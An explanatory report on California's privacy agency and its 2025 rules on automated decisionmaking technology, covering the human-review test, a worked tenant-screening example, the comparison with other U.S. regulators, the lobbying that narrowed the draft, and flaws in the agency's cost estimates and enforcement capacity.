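# The California Privacy Protection Agency's influence on U.S. rules for algorithmic decisions and AI

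## What the agency's rules require, and in what sense they were first

The California Privacy Protection Agency, known publicly as CalPrivacy since late 2025, writes and enforces the state's rules on how businesses handle personal information. In November 2020, voters passed Proposition 24, which amended the state's privacy statute, the California Consumer Privacy Act of 2018 (CCPA), and created the agency to carry it out. Under *Text of Proposed Laws Proposition 24*, the governor appoints the chair and one other member of the five-member board that runs the agency, and the attorney general, the Senate Rules Committee and the Speaker of the Assembly appoint one each. The state's Department of Justice, which the attorney general heads, handed over the job of writing privacy regulations to the agency but kept its power to sue. The department can also tell the agency to drop an investigation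 that the department wants to pursue itself, according to the California Secretary of State's 2020 voter guide.

Proposition 24 listed 22 topics for regulations, including automated decisions. The clause, now section 1798.185(a)(15) of the Civil Code, calls for rules on "access and opt-out rights" over businesses' use of automated decisionmaking technology (ADMT), including profiling. A business that answers an access request must give "meaningful information about the logic involved" and describe the likely outcome for the person. The clause does not define ADMT, list the decisions that matter or specify when a person may opt out, so voters left nearly all the substance to the board.

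They also set a deadline of 1 July 2022, which the agency missed by three years. It invited preliminary comments on these rules in February 2023, according to its rulemaking page, *CCPA Updates, Cybersecurity Audits, Risk Assessments, Automated Decisionmaking Technology*. It opened formal comment on 22 November 2024 and released a revised text on 9 May 2025. The board adopted that text on 24 July 2025 without further substantive changes, according to the agency's *Final Statement of Reasons and Updated Informative Digest*. The state's Office of Administrative Law, which must clear new regulations, signed its *Notice of Approval of Regulatory Action* (2025) on 22 September.

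### Which tools and which decisions

A business has obligations to people under these rules only if it uses ADMT for a "significant decision", and the rules define both terms more narrowly than they sound.

The agency's *California Consumer Privacy Act Regulations* (2026) define ADMT as technology that works on personal information and "uses computation to replace human decisionmaking or substantially replace human decisionmaking". A tool substantially replaces human decisionmaking when a business uses its output to decide "without human involvement". That last phrase has its own test, with three parts. The human reviewer must:

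1. know how to interpret the tool's output and use it to make the decision;
2. review and analyze the output, plus any other information relevant to the decision; and
3. have the authority to make or change the decision on the basis of that analysis.

The definition covers a tool unless its reviewer meets all three conditions. The 2024 draft's definition was wider and also covered tools that merely helped a person decide.

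The definition covers software regardless of how it works. It excludes spreadsheets, calculators, spam filters and similar tools only if they do not replace human decisionmaking, so a spreadsheet formula that rejects loan applicants by itself would count. The final rules never mention artificial intelligence. One commenter feared that companies would exploit the omission by relabeling their algorithms as AI and claiming an exemption, but the agency replied that the rules apply to any technology that meets the definition.

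A significant decision is one that gives or denies a person something in one of five areas:

- financial or lending services, such as credit, a bank account or an installment plan;
- housing;
- education, meaning admission, credentials, suspension and expulsion;
- work, meaning hiring, pay, the assignment of tasks, promotion, demotion, suspension and dismissal;
- healthcare services.

The rules expressly exclude advertising, and insurance is not on the list of covered decisions. The phrase "gives or denies" means that automatic approvals count as well as automatic rejections.

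The rules apply only to a "business" as the CCPA defines it, which is a for-profit company that does business in California, handles personal information and meets at least one of three thresholds. The thresholds, as reproduced by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, are annual gross revenue above $25 million, adjusted for inflation; buying, selling or sharing the personal information of at least 100,000 consumers or households a year; or earning at least half of revenue from selling or sharing such information. The revenue threshold rose to $26.625 million in January 2025, as the law firm Orrick reported in *California Privacy Protection Agency increases fines and penalties for 2025* (2024). The statute calls for an adjustment every odd-numbered January, so the next is due in January 2027, the month the ADMT duties begin.

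The rules do not cover government bodies or many non-profits, so a public university or a county hospital can automate decisions without having to notify anyone under them. The rules' definition of "consumer" includes employees, contractors and job applicants. The employment law firm Littler notes that the CCPA's privacy duties have applied to larger for-profit employers since 2023.

### One tenant-screening score, used three ways

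Suppose a company rents out several thousand apartments in California, enough to put its revenue above the threshold, and buys a screening score from a vendor. The score runs from 0 to 100 and is based on each applicant's credit history, income and past evictions.

If the software rejects every applicant who scores below 60 and nobody at the company reviews the rejections, the rules apply. The tool has replaced human decisionmaking, and a refusal to rent is a denial of housing. The rules exempt housing decisions based solely on whether a unit is vacant or whether the payment went through, but this decision is based on the applicant's score.

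Suppose the company hires a clerk who sees each rejection on a screen and clicks "approve" without opening the file. The rules still apply because the second part of the test requires the clerk to review and analyze information, even if the clerk knows what a score of 52 means and has the power to override it. The agency clearly had this arrangement in mind, since the notice to consumers may have to explain what a human does when their involvement falls short of the test.

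Finally, suppose a trained reviewer reads the score alongside references, pay slips and the applicant's explanation of an old eviction, and can rent to the applicant regardless of the score. This review meets all three parts of the test, so the score is no longer ADMT, and the company owes the applicant no ADMT notice, opt-out or explanation under these rules.

Much depends on the difference between the clerk and the trained reviewer, which is hard to see from outside. The test sets no minimum time per file and no rate at which the reviewer must disagree with the score. Someone who reads every file properly and agrees with the software 99 times in 100 passes, but on paper, so does someone whose employer merely describes the job that way. A rejected applicant cannot tell which kind of reviewer handled the file, and a company that claims to have a real reviewer has no duty to tell the applicant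 about the score. Finding out would take an investigation of what the reviewers actually do.

A business must carry out a risk assessment, a documented weighing of privacy risks against benefits, before it starts certain kinds of processing. These include using ADMT for a significant decision and processing sensitive personal information, such as Social Security numbers. A landlord who uses those numbers to run credit checks therefore probably has to do the assessment even with the trained reviewer in place.

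### What the landlord owes the applicant

The landlord whose software rejects applicants automatically must first give them a pre-use notice, at or before the moment the landlord collects the information that the software will process. The notice must state the specific purpose of using the software in plain language; "to make a significant decision" is too generic under the agency's rules. It must also explain what kinds of personal information affect the score, how the landlord uses the score, and what happens instead if the applicant opts out. The landlord can leave out trade secrets and details that would help fraudsters.

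The second duty is to let applicants opt out. The landlord must offer at least two ways to do so, and a landlord who deals with applicants online must put a link to an opt-out form in the notice. A cookie banner alone is not enough. The landlord cannot require the kind of identity verification needed for access requests. If the applicant opts out before the software runs, the landlord may not run it on that person. If the applicant opts out later, the landlord has up to 15 business days to stop and must pass the instruction on to the vendor.

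The opt-out requirement has exceptions, and the most important one is open to every business. A landlord, for example, need not offer an opt-out if applicants can appeal to a person with the power to overturn the decision. That person must know how to interpret the score, must analyze it, and must consider whatever the applicant sends in.

This describes almost the same person as the human involvement test does. A landlord who has a qualified human review every file before the decision is outside the ADMT rules entirely. If the human instead reviews only the decisions that applicants appeal, the landlord escapes the opt-out but must still provide the notice and the explanation. The appeal route looks much cheaper, since most people never appeal anything, and large landlords and lenders will very likely favor it. An appeal can reverse a bad decision, which a late opt-out cannot, but it doesn't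 let the applicant avoid the software in the first place.

There are two more exceptions to the opt-out requirement. Employers and schools need not offer an opt-out from a tool they use solely to judge an applicant's ability to do the job or the coursework, and employers need not offer one from a tool they use solely to assign work or set pay. Under both exceptions, the tool must work for its purpose and must not unlawfully discriminate. Neither exception covers promotion, demotion, suspension or dismissal, so an employer must offer an opt-out or a human appeal for those decisions.

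The third duty is access. An applicant can ask what the landlord used the software for, how it processed the applicant's information to reach its output, and how that output led to the decision. A general description of the product is not enough, because the explanation has to let applicants understand how the software treated their own information. The trade-secret exception also applies here, and vendors of scoring software have an interest in reading it broadly.

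If the vendor trained the tool on personal information, it must give the landlord the facts needed for a risk assessment. That assessment must explain the tool's logic and limitations. Its stated goal, which comes from Proposition 24, is "restricting or prohibiting" processing whose privacy risks outweigh its benefits, but the business itself decides whether they do. The business routinely sends the agency only a count of its assessments, some categories of information and an executive's attestation under penalty of perjury. The agency or the attorney general can demand the full reports, which the business must then produce within 30 days.

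These duties start on different dates, which the agency laid out in its announcement, *California Finalizes Regulations to Strengthen Consumers' Privacy*, and in the rules themselves:

| Date | What begins or falls due |
|---|---|
| 1 January 2026 | The rules take effect. A business must assess risks before it starts any new high-risk processing. |
| 1 January 2027 | Notice, opt-out or appeal, and access for ADMT in significant decisions. |
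| 31 December 2027 | Risk assessments for processing that was already under way when the rules took effect. |
| 1 April 2028 | First risk-assessment summaries go to the agency. |

A landlord who has used the same score since 2024 must therefore start notifying applicants almost a year before the risk assessment is due. As of December 2026, no applicant has had an enforceable right to any of the ADMT protections.

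### First at what?

At least four sets of binding U.S. rules on ADMT predate the agency's. The agency chose its words carefully in its *Annual Report 2025* (2025), writing that the regulations "set a national precedent for regulating ADMT" and reserving "first-of-its-kind" for the cybersecurity audits in the same package.

The strongest evidence against the claim that California's rules were first comes from Colorado. The state's attorney general finalized rules under the Colorado Privacy Act in March 2023, and they took effect on 1 July that year. They detail a right to opt out of profiling used in decisions about housing, lending, insurance, education, healthcare and other matters. They also divide automated processing into three categories by the level of human involvement. "Solely automated" processing has no human involvement. In "human reviewed" processing, someone looks at the output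 but doesn't meaningfully consider it. In "human involved" processing, someone meaningfully considers the data or the output and has the authority to change the result. People can opt out of solely automated and human reviewed profiling, but a company may refuse a request to opt out of human involved profiling.

The tenant-screening example comes out the same way under those categories. Applicants can opt out if the software rejects people automatically or a clerk rubber-stamps its decisions, but they have no guaranteed opt-out if a trained reviewer decides. A Denver landlord large enough to fall under the Colorado act has had to make these distinctions since the middle of 2023, three and a half years before a Los Angeles landlord will. When a trained reviewer decides, Colorado also requires a company that refuses the opt-out to explain the profiling and the human's role in it, whereas a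 California company owes the applicant nothing under the ADMT rules.

The other three are narrower. New York City's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection adopted rules on automated hiring and promotion tools in April 2023 and began enforcing them that July. Employers using these tools must get an independent bias audit, publish a summary of it and notify candidates. In November 2023, a Colorado Division of Insurance regulation took effect that required life insurers to govern and document their use of outside consumer data, algorithms and predictive models, to prevent unfair racial discrimination. California's Civil Rights Council wrote employment discrimination rules for "automated-decision systems" that took effect on 1 October 2025. Those rules cover even systems that only facilitate a human decision, so a hiring score that a trained recruiter weighs with other evidence can be covered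 by the civil rights rules but not by the privacy agency's.

The claim that the agency was first holds only if "regulator" means a dedicated privacy agency. An attorney general with rulemaking power, a city department, an insurance division and a civil rights council are all regulators in the ordinary sense, and all four finalized their rules earlier, whichever date one uses. The Office of Administrative Law approved the rules of the last of the four, the Civil Rights Council, in June 2025, before the privacy agency's board had voted. All four sets of rules are binding, as the agency's are, unlike voluntary frameworks and guidance. The agency's ADMT duties are the only ones in the group that do not yet apply.

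Whether the agency was first also depends on what "ADMT" means. If it is only a label, the claim is true but uninformative, because other regulators used other labels. The law firm Bass, Berry & Sims observes in *Navigating the CPPA's New Regulations on Automated Decision-Making* that other consumer privacy laws regulate "profiling" instead. If "ADMT" means software that makes important decisions about people, Colorado had already regulated it.

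Two narrower versions of the claim are correct. One is that the agency was the first dedicated privacy agency in the United States to finalize such rules. This means little, because the agency describes itself as the country's only independent privacy agency.

California's regulations were first in scope, as the first in force in the U.S. to give people rights over automated decisions across several sectors, covering workers as well as tenants and borrowers. Colorado's privacy rules also cross sectors, but the Colorado Privacy Act excludes people acting as employees or job applicants. The New York City and Civil Rights Council rules cover only employment, and the insurance regulation gives individuals no comparable rights.

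Even this claim needs qualification. For workers, the notice and the right of access are new and fairly complete, but exceptions for hiring, task assignment and pay remove much of the opt-out. The claim also covers only regulations, not statutes. In 2024 Colorado's legislature passed a cross-sector AI law that included employment. It never took effect, and its replacement starts on 1 January 2027, the same day as California's ADMT duties.

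The agency called its approach consistent with those of the European Union and Colorado. The phrase "meaningful information about the logic involved" in Proposition 24 comes from the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, which has applied since 2018.

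## What was cut from the rules, and who pressed for it

The 2024 draft would have applied to far more software than the final rules do, partly because it defined ADMT more broadly. The final definition covers tools that "substantially replace" human decisionmaking, while the draft also covered tools that "substantially facilitate" it. A March 2024 version, reproduced in the AI policy database AGORA as *CPPA Draft Risk Assessment and Automated Decisionmaking Technology Regulations* (2024), defined "substantially facilitate" as using a tool's output as "a key factor" in a human's decision, such as when a reviewer relies on a score as a primary factor. Under the 2024 draft, the landlord whose trained reviewer weighs a screening score against references and pay slips would still have had ADMT duties to the applicant if the score was a key factor.

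The agency also removed or narrowed several uses of software that would have triggered duties:

| Subject | The 2024 draft | The final rules |
|---|---|---|
| Significant decisions | Also covered insurance, criminal justice, and essential goods and services such as groceries and fuel | Five areas, without these |
| Artificial intelligence | Defined, and named in the risk-assessment rules | Not mentioned |
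| Profiling for behavioral advertising | Notice, opt-out, access and a risk assessment, even if a business used only its own customers' data | No ADMT duties; a risk assessment if the business sells or shares the data |
| Systematic observation of workers, students and public places | ADMT duties and a risk assessment | A risk assessment only, and for public places only at sensitive locations |
| Training AI or ADMT on personal information | Notice, opt-out and a risk assessment if the tool was capable of certain uses, including deepfakes | A risk assessment only, for fewer uses, and only if the business intends them |

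Deleting "artificial intelligence" probably mattered least, because the rules still apply to AI that meets the definition of ADMT, though it got much of the attention. Cutting behavioral advertising affected many more companies. Agency staff had previously modeled scenarios in which 25%, 50% or 100% of the firms subject to the CCPA would have ADMT duties, and the figures were so high because of behavioral advertising. After the cut, staff put the share at 10% at most, according to the transcript of the agency's 1 May meeting, *Board Meeting* (2025). A CalMatters story published by Jefferson Public Radio, *California regulator weakens AI rules, giving Big Tech more leeway*, reported that 90% of the businesses originally covered would no longer have to comply, which is right only if one starts from the 100% scenario.

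### From the broad draft to the final vote

Ashkan Soltani, the agency's executive director, and Vinhcent Le, the board member who had led the drafting of the ADMT rules, both left before the board made these cuts. CalMatters described both as pro-consumer. Soltani's successor, Tom Kemp, had been in the job for two days when the board met on 4 April 2025. The agency's transcript of its 27 January 2025 meeting still lists Le as a member, and advocates later complained that Le had been removed that month. Brandie Nonnecke was on the board by 19 February.

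In *CCPA Rulemaking* (2025), sent on 18 February, the California Chamber of Commerce asked the agency to strike every reference to AI, drop the provisions on behavioral advertising and ADMT training, and limit the opt-out to significant decisions made without human involvement. The next day, 18 state legislators submitted a letter on Legislature letterhead, *Public Comment on ADMT Regulations* (2025), telling the board that it had no authority to regulate AI and urging it to "redraft all of your regulations" to reduce the cost to Californians. The lead signer, Assemblymember Jacqui Irwin, later confirmed that the Chamber had drafted the letter, according to Bloomberg Law's *California Lawmakers Recruited to Fight Privacy Agency's AI Rule* (2025). The Chamber declined to say whether it had played a role.

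The text that staff prepared for the April meeting contained only "relatively minor substantive changes" and some later deadlines, according to Privacy World's *The Future for California's Latest Generation of Privacy Regulations Is Uncertain* (2025). The board itself ordered the larger cutbacks at the public meeting on 4 April. The agency's transcript of that meeting (2025) shows that the board considered three definitions of ADMT. The broadest, favored by civil society groups, would have covered software that merely assists a human decision. The narrowest, favored by businesses and trade groups, would have covered only solely automated decisions. The four members taking part chose the middle definition, which staff had based on European guidance and Colorado's privacy rules. It became the three-part human involvement test.

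On 15 April, 28 unions and advocacy groups and three academics called the pressure on the agency "an anti-democratic assault" in an open letter published by TechEquity (2025). They asked the board to carry on with the rules that voters had ordered. Governor Gavin Newsom took the other side in a letter on 23 April (Fisher Phillips, *Newsom vs. Privacy Watchdog*, 2025), writing that the agency could do what Proposition 24 required "without venturing into areas beyond its mandate". His letter, which KQED's *Newsom Signals to California Privacy Watchdog That He's on Big Tech's Side* quotes, includes the words "As my office has relayed to Agency staff over the last year", so the governor's office had been making its case in private long before then.

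The board voted unanimously on 1 May to put the narrowed text out for comment. Chair Jennifer Urban praised the staff's work but said the text now favored businesses more than the board had asked for in April. Urban said the board had "really cut to the bone" of what the statute requires, according to the privacy professionals' association IAPP. In Urban's view, the board could not remove much more and still meet the requirements of Proposition 24.

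All five members voted for the final rules on 24 July. Kemp told them that California would set the "gold standard" even after the changes, according to the agency's transcript of the meeting (2025). In a statement the same day, CalChamber (2025) still predicted "significant harm" to the state's economy and complained that the governor's and legislators' requests seemed "to have fallen on deaf ears".

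### The dispute over the agency's mandate

The Chamber and the legislators based their argument on three premises, and the agency answered each one. Most of its answers are in *FSOR Appendix B*, its replies to comments on the narrowed text.

1. **Proposition 24 gave the agency a mandate over privacy only.** The Chamber added that the measure created no separate right to opt out of ADMT. On its reading, the agency could only explain how existing opt-outs, such as the one from the sale of personal information, apply when a business uses ADMT. The agency replied that the statute orders rules on access and opt-out rights "with respect to" businesses' use of ADMT and does not restrict them to solely automated decisions. It also cited its general power to adopt rules that further the statute's purposes.
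2. **The draft regulated AI in general.** The Chamber objected to more than 45 pages of ADMT rules on bias, explainability, model training and other matters that it associated with AI laws. It argued that software which only supports a decision does not make one, and that training a model decides nothing about any particular person. The agency replied that its rules protect personal information whatever technology a business uses. Staff also told the board that meeting the definition of ADMT creates no duties by itself; a business has duties only if it puts the tool to one of the listed uses.
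3. **Regulating AI is the legislature's work.** The legislators pointed to the many AI bills that they had debated in 2024. The Chamber noted that some of the draft's requirements resembled bills that had failed, and that lawmakers had taken a reporting role for the agency out of one of them. The agency replied that the CCPA delegates these rules to it. Urban told the board that the rules were mandatory, so dropping ADMT entirely would create a legal risk of its own.

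The first premise is true, but it doesn't help the opponents much, because voters explicitly included automated decisions in the privacy mandate. The Chamber's reading of the opt-out clause seems strained, since voters who wanted only to explain existing opt-outs would have had little reason to pair "opt-out" with "access" and attach both to a particular technology.

The second premise is stronger, at least against the provisions on training. A right to opt out of having one's information used for training is hard to derive from a clause about automated decisions. Risk assessments are easier to defend because a separate clause requires them wherever processing poses a significant risk to privacy. The final rules draw the same distinction, since training can still require a risk assessment but no longer triggers an opt-out.

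As for the third premise, legislators can pass their own AI laws without cancelling the instruction voters gave the agency. In practice, the board did defer to the legislature, and IAPP reported that members agreed to remove the term "artificial intelligence" to leave room for a comprehensive AI law. But the agency never conceded the legal point, and said it was using its discretion in deleting the term to "simplify implementation at this time". Because the board withdrew the broader text, no court will rule on whether the agency could have adopted it.

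One of the agency's own board members, Alastair Mactaggart, also criticized the draft. He had helped write Proposition 24, and he told the April meeting that its drafters had taken the ADMT language from the EU's General Data Protection Regulation. They had left out the word "solely" because they feared it would create a "huge loophole", a choice he now regretted. He thought the draft used a privacy statute to regulate "all use of AI with respect to humans". He particularly objected to the advertising provisions, because the proposition's drafters had deliberately allowed businesses to advertise to their own customers.

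Staff replied that the draft did not forbid such advertising, and that the board was deciding whether a business should assess the risks first. That answers the claim about risk assessments, but it answers less fully for the ADMT duties, which would have let customers opt out of the profiling. Mactaggart's memory of what the drafters meant is useful evidence, but the text voters enacted does not contain the word "solely".

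### How far lobbying explains the retreat

Timing is the first reason to infer that lobbying caused the cuts. The board sent the broad draft out for comment in November 2024 and dropped much of it in April 2025. The statute had not changed in between, but the business campaign had grown and legislators had joined it. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC, 2025), an advocacy group, blamed "immense pressure from the tech industry, some state lawmakers, and Gov. Gavin Newsom."

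The content of the cuts is better evidence than their timing. The agency did most of what the Chamber had asked for in February: it deleted the references to AI, dropped behavioral advertising, removed training from the ADMT duties and limited those duties to decisions without human involvement. The Chamber also wanted the agency to delete all advance notices about ADMT and to tie the opt-out to sensitive personal information, but the final rules keep the notices and cover personal information of any kind. Labor and consumer groups wrote in EPIC's *Coalition Comment to the CPPA on Rulemaking on Risk Assessment* that the agency had adopted none of the recommendations in their letter of 9 January.

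Comment counts are weak evidence of who influenced the rules. Soltani said businesses and their representatives submitted 90% of the comments at one stage, but that was before the agency held listening sessions around the state in 2024. Staff counted 626 commenters in the formal comment period that ended in February 2025. About 430 of them belonged to a letter-writing campaign that supported the draft, yet the board still cut it back. About 165 submissions came from industry and 13 from civil society organizations. Industry's share was about a quarter of the total, or 93% excluding individual consumers. Even the 93% figure is misleading, because 56 labor and consumer groups sent a single joint comment.

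The legal detail in the industry comments seems to have moved board members. Business groups had warned of legal action in February, according to Daily Journal's *Tech industry clashes with California Privacy Agency over AI, data rules* (2025). In April, Mactaggart described "a wall of comments from industry that seem actually very credible" and told colleagues that many parties would sue repeatedly if the board passed the draft. One possible claim he listed was that mandatory notices and risk assessments are compelled speech under the First Amendment. Another member, Jeffrey Worthe, agreed that the board "went too far in some places" and suggested taking ADMT out of the package. Because much of the fear of lawsuits came from lobbyists, it is a poor alternative to lobbying as an explanation for the cuts.

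Doubts about the agency's authority are a stronger rival explanation for the cuts, because some of them predate the letters from the governor and legislators. Mactaggart had been objecting for well over a year by April 2025, and Consumer Watchdog's *CA Privacy Agency OKs Watered Down Algorithmic Regulations* also places these objections before the letters. Yet they had not stopped the board from advancing the broad draft in November 2024. Urban and the staff never accepted that the agency lacked authority. Urban told the April meeting that authority was "not really the question before us" and that members had to decide how far to use it as a matter of policy. On 1 May, staff reminded the board that it could restore the wider profiling and training provisions, but it chose not to.

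Changes in the board's membership explain less than critics suggest. Urban, Worthe, Mactaggart and Drew Liebert, the four members who agreed on the narrower definition in April, had all served with Le in January. Nonnecke, who replaced Le, was not among them, so the replacement cannot have decided the outcome. Le's absence may still have affected the debate, since nobody else on the board had led the drafting. Worthe also recalled that the earlier vote was meant to get public reactions and did not commit the board to the text, so some of the support for the 2024 draft was probably weak from the start.

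The governor's letter arrived 19 days after the April meeting, so it cannot have caused what happened there. The year of private contact before the letter could have, though staff were still proposing only minor changes just before the meeting. The letter may have influenced the second round of cuts, because it came between the board's instructions in April and the text of 1 May, which Urban said went further than those instructions. Staff attributed their revisions to the board's wish to simplify the rules and reduce costs, and nobody involved has publicly credited the governor.

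The business campaign was very likely a major cause of the retreat. The board already had one determined opponent and at least one lukewarm supporter, and elected officials helped the campaign. It's much less clear that the agency was captured. A captured board would presumably have limited the definition to solely automated decisions, as businesses had asked and Mactaggart's own remarks supported.

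### Reviewers in name only

Critics of the narrower definition think companies will escape it by assigning a person to oversee the software and changing nothing else. Consumer Watchdog warned that humans might monitor decisions "in name only". Other commenters told the agency that people tend to defer to automated recommendations even when they are supposed to check them, and asked it to require that reviewers have "sufficient authority, resources, and time". Several objected that a company could in effect exempt itself from the rules through self-certification.

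The agency declined to change the wording. It replied that the definition sets a "performance-based standard", so the test is what the reviewer does. A business that wrongly treats itself as exempt is breaking the law. The agency added that the duty to analyze the tool's output already includes spending the necessary time on it.

Urban had given the board an example of the problem in April. State law required a doctor at a health insurer to review denials of claims, and the doctor made 60,000 such decisions in one month by checking a box. That is about one every ten seconds in a 160-hour working month. Nobody could analyze a medical claim in that time, so this doctor would fail the final rules' test. The agency is right that its text does not excuse rubber-stamping, and the critics' wording would have added little to the legal standard. The critics have a stronger point about detection, because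 an employer or landlord is the first to judge whether its own reviewers meet the test.

New York City's law on automated hiring tools, Local Law 144, leaves a similar judgment to employers, and commenters cited it to the agency as a warning. *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024) reports on the law's early months, when 155 student investigators searched the websites of 391 employers for the required bias audits and notices. They found audits from 18 employers, under 5% of the sample, and notices from 13.

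The other 373 employers did not necessarily break the law. Some may have used no automated tools, and others may have decided that their tools fell outside the law, which covers only those that "substantially assist or replace" discretionary decisions. An outsider cannot tell these employers from ones that ignored the law, so the researchers called the result "null compliance".

The New York State Comptroller's office later audited the city's enforcement and reported the results in *Enforcement of Local Law 144* (2025). The city's enforcement department had reviewed 32 companies and identified one case of noncompliance, while the state's auditors found at least 17 potential cases among the same companies.

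California's agency can demand a company's risk assessments, and its test of human involvement is more exact than New York's. But the ADMT rules do not require companies to publish anything comparable to a bias audit, so researchers could not repeat the New York study in California by searching websites.

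## What the outcome shows about the agency's capacity to regulate

State capacity is a government body's ability to do what the law requires of it. The final rules are narrow partly because the agency's board chose to do less than it could, so their narrowness alone doesn't show that a state privacy agency is too weak to regulate automated decisions. Judging the agency's capacity requires looking separately at its legal authority, analysis, staff and money, and enforcement. The agency had more authority than it used, but its economic analysis was poor and its ability to enforce the ADMT rules is doubtful.

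### Authority under the threat of lawsuits

The board narrowed its draft without conceding that the law required it to. It adopted narrower rules than it could have attempted, partly because it feared lawsuits.

A lawsuit can hurt a small agency even if the agency would probably win. Lawyers defending one rule have less time to write the next. Opponents can bring several cases on different grounds, and a judge may suspend a rule while a case runs. The agency had also packaged the ADMT rules with those on cybersecurity audits and risk assessments, so a lawsuit over one part could have delayed the rest. California agencies have one year to complete a formal rulemaking before they must start again, as the law firm Squire Patton Boggs explained in National Law Review's *Revised Draft California Privacy Regulations Lessen Impact on Business* (2025). When the board met in April 2025, it had less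 than eight months left.

The firm identified several changes that made the rules harder to challenge as compelled speech under the First Amendment. The 2024 draft prohibited processing whose privacy risks outweighed its benefits, but the final rules only call this the goal of a risk assessment. A business must still weigh the risks against the benefits, but it can leave that analysis out of the report that the agency may demand. These changes lowered the legal risk, but they will also make it harder for the agency to challenge a business's judgment that a risky use is worthwhile. The board chose these changes, though a bigger agency might have chosen differently.

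The board can still amend the rules. The agency's *Meeting Notice & Agenda* (2026) for November listed possible amendments to the sections on ADMT opt-outs and access, less than two months before those duties begin. The amendments appeared under an item on opt-out preference signals and other updates, which doesn't suggest a return to the 2024 draft.

Congress could take much of this authority away. Staff told the agency's board on 1 May that a House bill introduced in spring 2026 would override state privacy laws and leave enforcement to the Federal Trade Commission and state attorneys general. The agency opposed the bill, and its executive director, Tom Kemp, planned to lobby against such proposals in Washington, according to Bloomberg Law's *California Agency Girds for Fight Over Federal Data Privacy Bill* (2026).

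### The economic estimates

California requires an economic assessment of any regulation likely to have an impact of more than $50 million in a year. The agency's August 2024 *Standardized Regulatory Impact Assessment Summary* estimated that an earlier draft would cover 52,326 businesses and cost them $3.5 billion in the first year. Cybersecurity audits accounted for $2.0 billion of that and the ADMT rules for $835 million.

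After the board narrowed the draft, staff cut the estimated ten-year cost of the whole package from $9.7 billion to $4.8 billion, according to the agency's final statement of reasons. Part of that reduction came from correcting an assumption, and would have happened even if the board had changed nothing. Staff decided that they should have assumed from the start that every business already follows a cybersecurity framework, which lowered the estimated hours for each audit by 30%.

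Press reports of a fall from $834 million to $143 million referred only to the estimated first-year cost of the ADMT rules. The estimated first-year cost of the whole package fell by about $2.25 billion, or 64%, as National Law Review reported. The ADMT estimate fell by 83%, and a single changed assumption can explain the entire drop. The original estimate matches the average cost of staff's 25%, 50% and 100% scenarios, in which an average of 58% of covered businesses had ADMT duties. Staff later lowered that share to 10%, or 5,233 businesses, which is also an 83% cut, while the cost per affected business stayed at about $27,000. Staff based the 10% on the agency's "knowledge and expertise", so the reliability of the $143 million estimate depends on that guess.

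The estimated benefits are $282 billion over ten years, all from cybercrime losses that businesses would avoid. Staff attributed these savings to the audits and risk assessments alone. They could not estimate the dollar value of the automated decision-making technology (ADMT) rules to a rejected tenant or job applicant, so the totals include $448 million in costs for those rules and no benefits.

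The agency's estimate of the benefits also rests on a mathematical error. *Comments on August 2024 CPPA SRIA* (Genest and Williams, 2024), a review of the 2024 assessment by two consultants for the California Chamber of Commerce, found that staff had miscalculated the growth of cybercrime losses. Staff divided the total percentage increase between 2016 and 2023 by eight, then compounded the result into the future. For corporate data breaches this gave growth of 66% a year, which would have made losses almost 35 times as large after seven years. The consultants' figures imply that these losses grew to only about 6.3 times their 2016 level, which is 30% a year. With corrected rates, the consultants projected reported losses of $9.2 billion in 2036, compared with the agency's $105.2 billion.

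The consultants are right about this arithmetic, and anyone can check it, though the Chamber wanted weaker rules. The agency seems to have kept the error. Its final estimate covers 2028 to 2037 instead of 2027 to 2036, and the benefit in the last year rose from $66.3 billion to $111 billion. One more year of growth at 66% would account for nearly all of that increase. This is probably why the estimated benefits rose even though the board had weakened the rules and delayed the audits.

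The error alone does not turn the gain into a loss, since even a tenth of $282 billion is far more than $4.8 billion. The consultants' prediction of a net loss depends on other objections. They had good reason to question why staff multiplied all reported losses by five. Staff had relied on an FBI finding that victims report only 20% of ransomware crimes, but ransomware made up about 1% of the losses. The consultants also objected that staff had left out the costs to companies based in other states and the cost of running a manual process for people who opt out of ADMT, both of which are real. Their warning that the rules could cost tens of billions of dollars a year by slowing the adoption of AI was much more speculative.

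The agency's *Economic and Fiscal Impact Statement*, the form that accompanied the final rules, contains a stranger result. Here are its figures beside those for the 2024 draft:

| Option | Ten-year cost | Ten-year benefit |
|---|---|---|
| The 2024 draft | $9.7 billion | $186 billion |
| Final rules | $4.8 billion | $282 billion |
| "Less stringent" alternative | $7.8 billion | $60.1 billion |
| "More stringent" alternative | $19.6 billion | $186 billion |

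Staff probably updated the figures for the rules but not for the alternatives. Taken literally, the figures mean that the agency rejected a more lenient option that would have cost businesses $3 billion more. The benefit listed for the stricter option is exactly that of the 2024 draft, and in 2024 staff wrote that they lacked the information to estimate any extra benefit from stricter rules. The lenient option on the form drops profiling for advertising, which the final rules do too. At $7.8 billion, that option makes sense as a cheaper version of the $9.7 billion draft.

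The agency therefore had no current figures to support its formal finding that no alternative would be equally effective and less burdensome, though the comparison does not show that the board passed over a cheaper or better option. Narrowing the rules was a policy choice by the board, but a growth rate that does not reproduce its own data and a comparison with outdated alternatives are failures of analysis.

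### Staff, money and five years of rulemaking

The agency's budget for the year to June 2027 is $19.7 million, up from $16.6 million, according to Chitambira's August presentation to the board, *Administrative & Budget Update* (2026). That is about $376 for each business the agency thinks the CCPA covers. Chitambira reported 53 authorized positions in February, and the new budget adds nine. Almost two-thirds of the budget increase comes from a fund for regulating data brokers, companies that sell personal information about people they have no direct relationship with.

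Enforcement staff were already overloaded. Consumers had sent the agency more than 10,000 complaints since 2023, including over 6,000 in 2025, according to the Senate Committee on Budget and Fiscal Review's *Subcommittee No. 4 Agenda* (2026). Each enforcement attorney had about 58 CCPA cases, and thousands more were waiting for an investigation. Attorneys spent a quarter of their time sorting complaints. For more than a year, the agency had also been moving staff from CCPA investigations to cases under the Delete Act, a 2023 state law that requires data brokers to register and to delete people's information on request. The agency asked for six more enforcement positions, which would cost $1.6 million in the first year.

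The agency's forecast of what the new rules would cost it is hard to believe. Its impact statement estimates $129,035 in ongoing costs for answering complaints and handling filings about audits and risk assessments, plus a one-time $44,625 for web forms. The ongoing amount would pay for about half of one of the agency's six enforcement positions. It may be enough to receive the filings, but it includes nothing for investigating whether they are true.

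The rulemaking was slow, too. The agency first asked for written comments in September 2021 and received more than 75, totaling over 850 pages. It held information and stakeholder sessions in 2022, received another 1,000 pages of comments in 2023 and held three more sessions in 2024, all before the formal process began. Businesses do not have to comply with the ADMT rules until January 2027, more than five years after the first request for comments.

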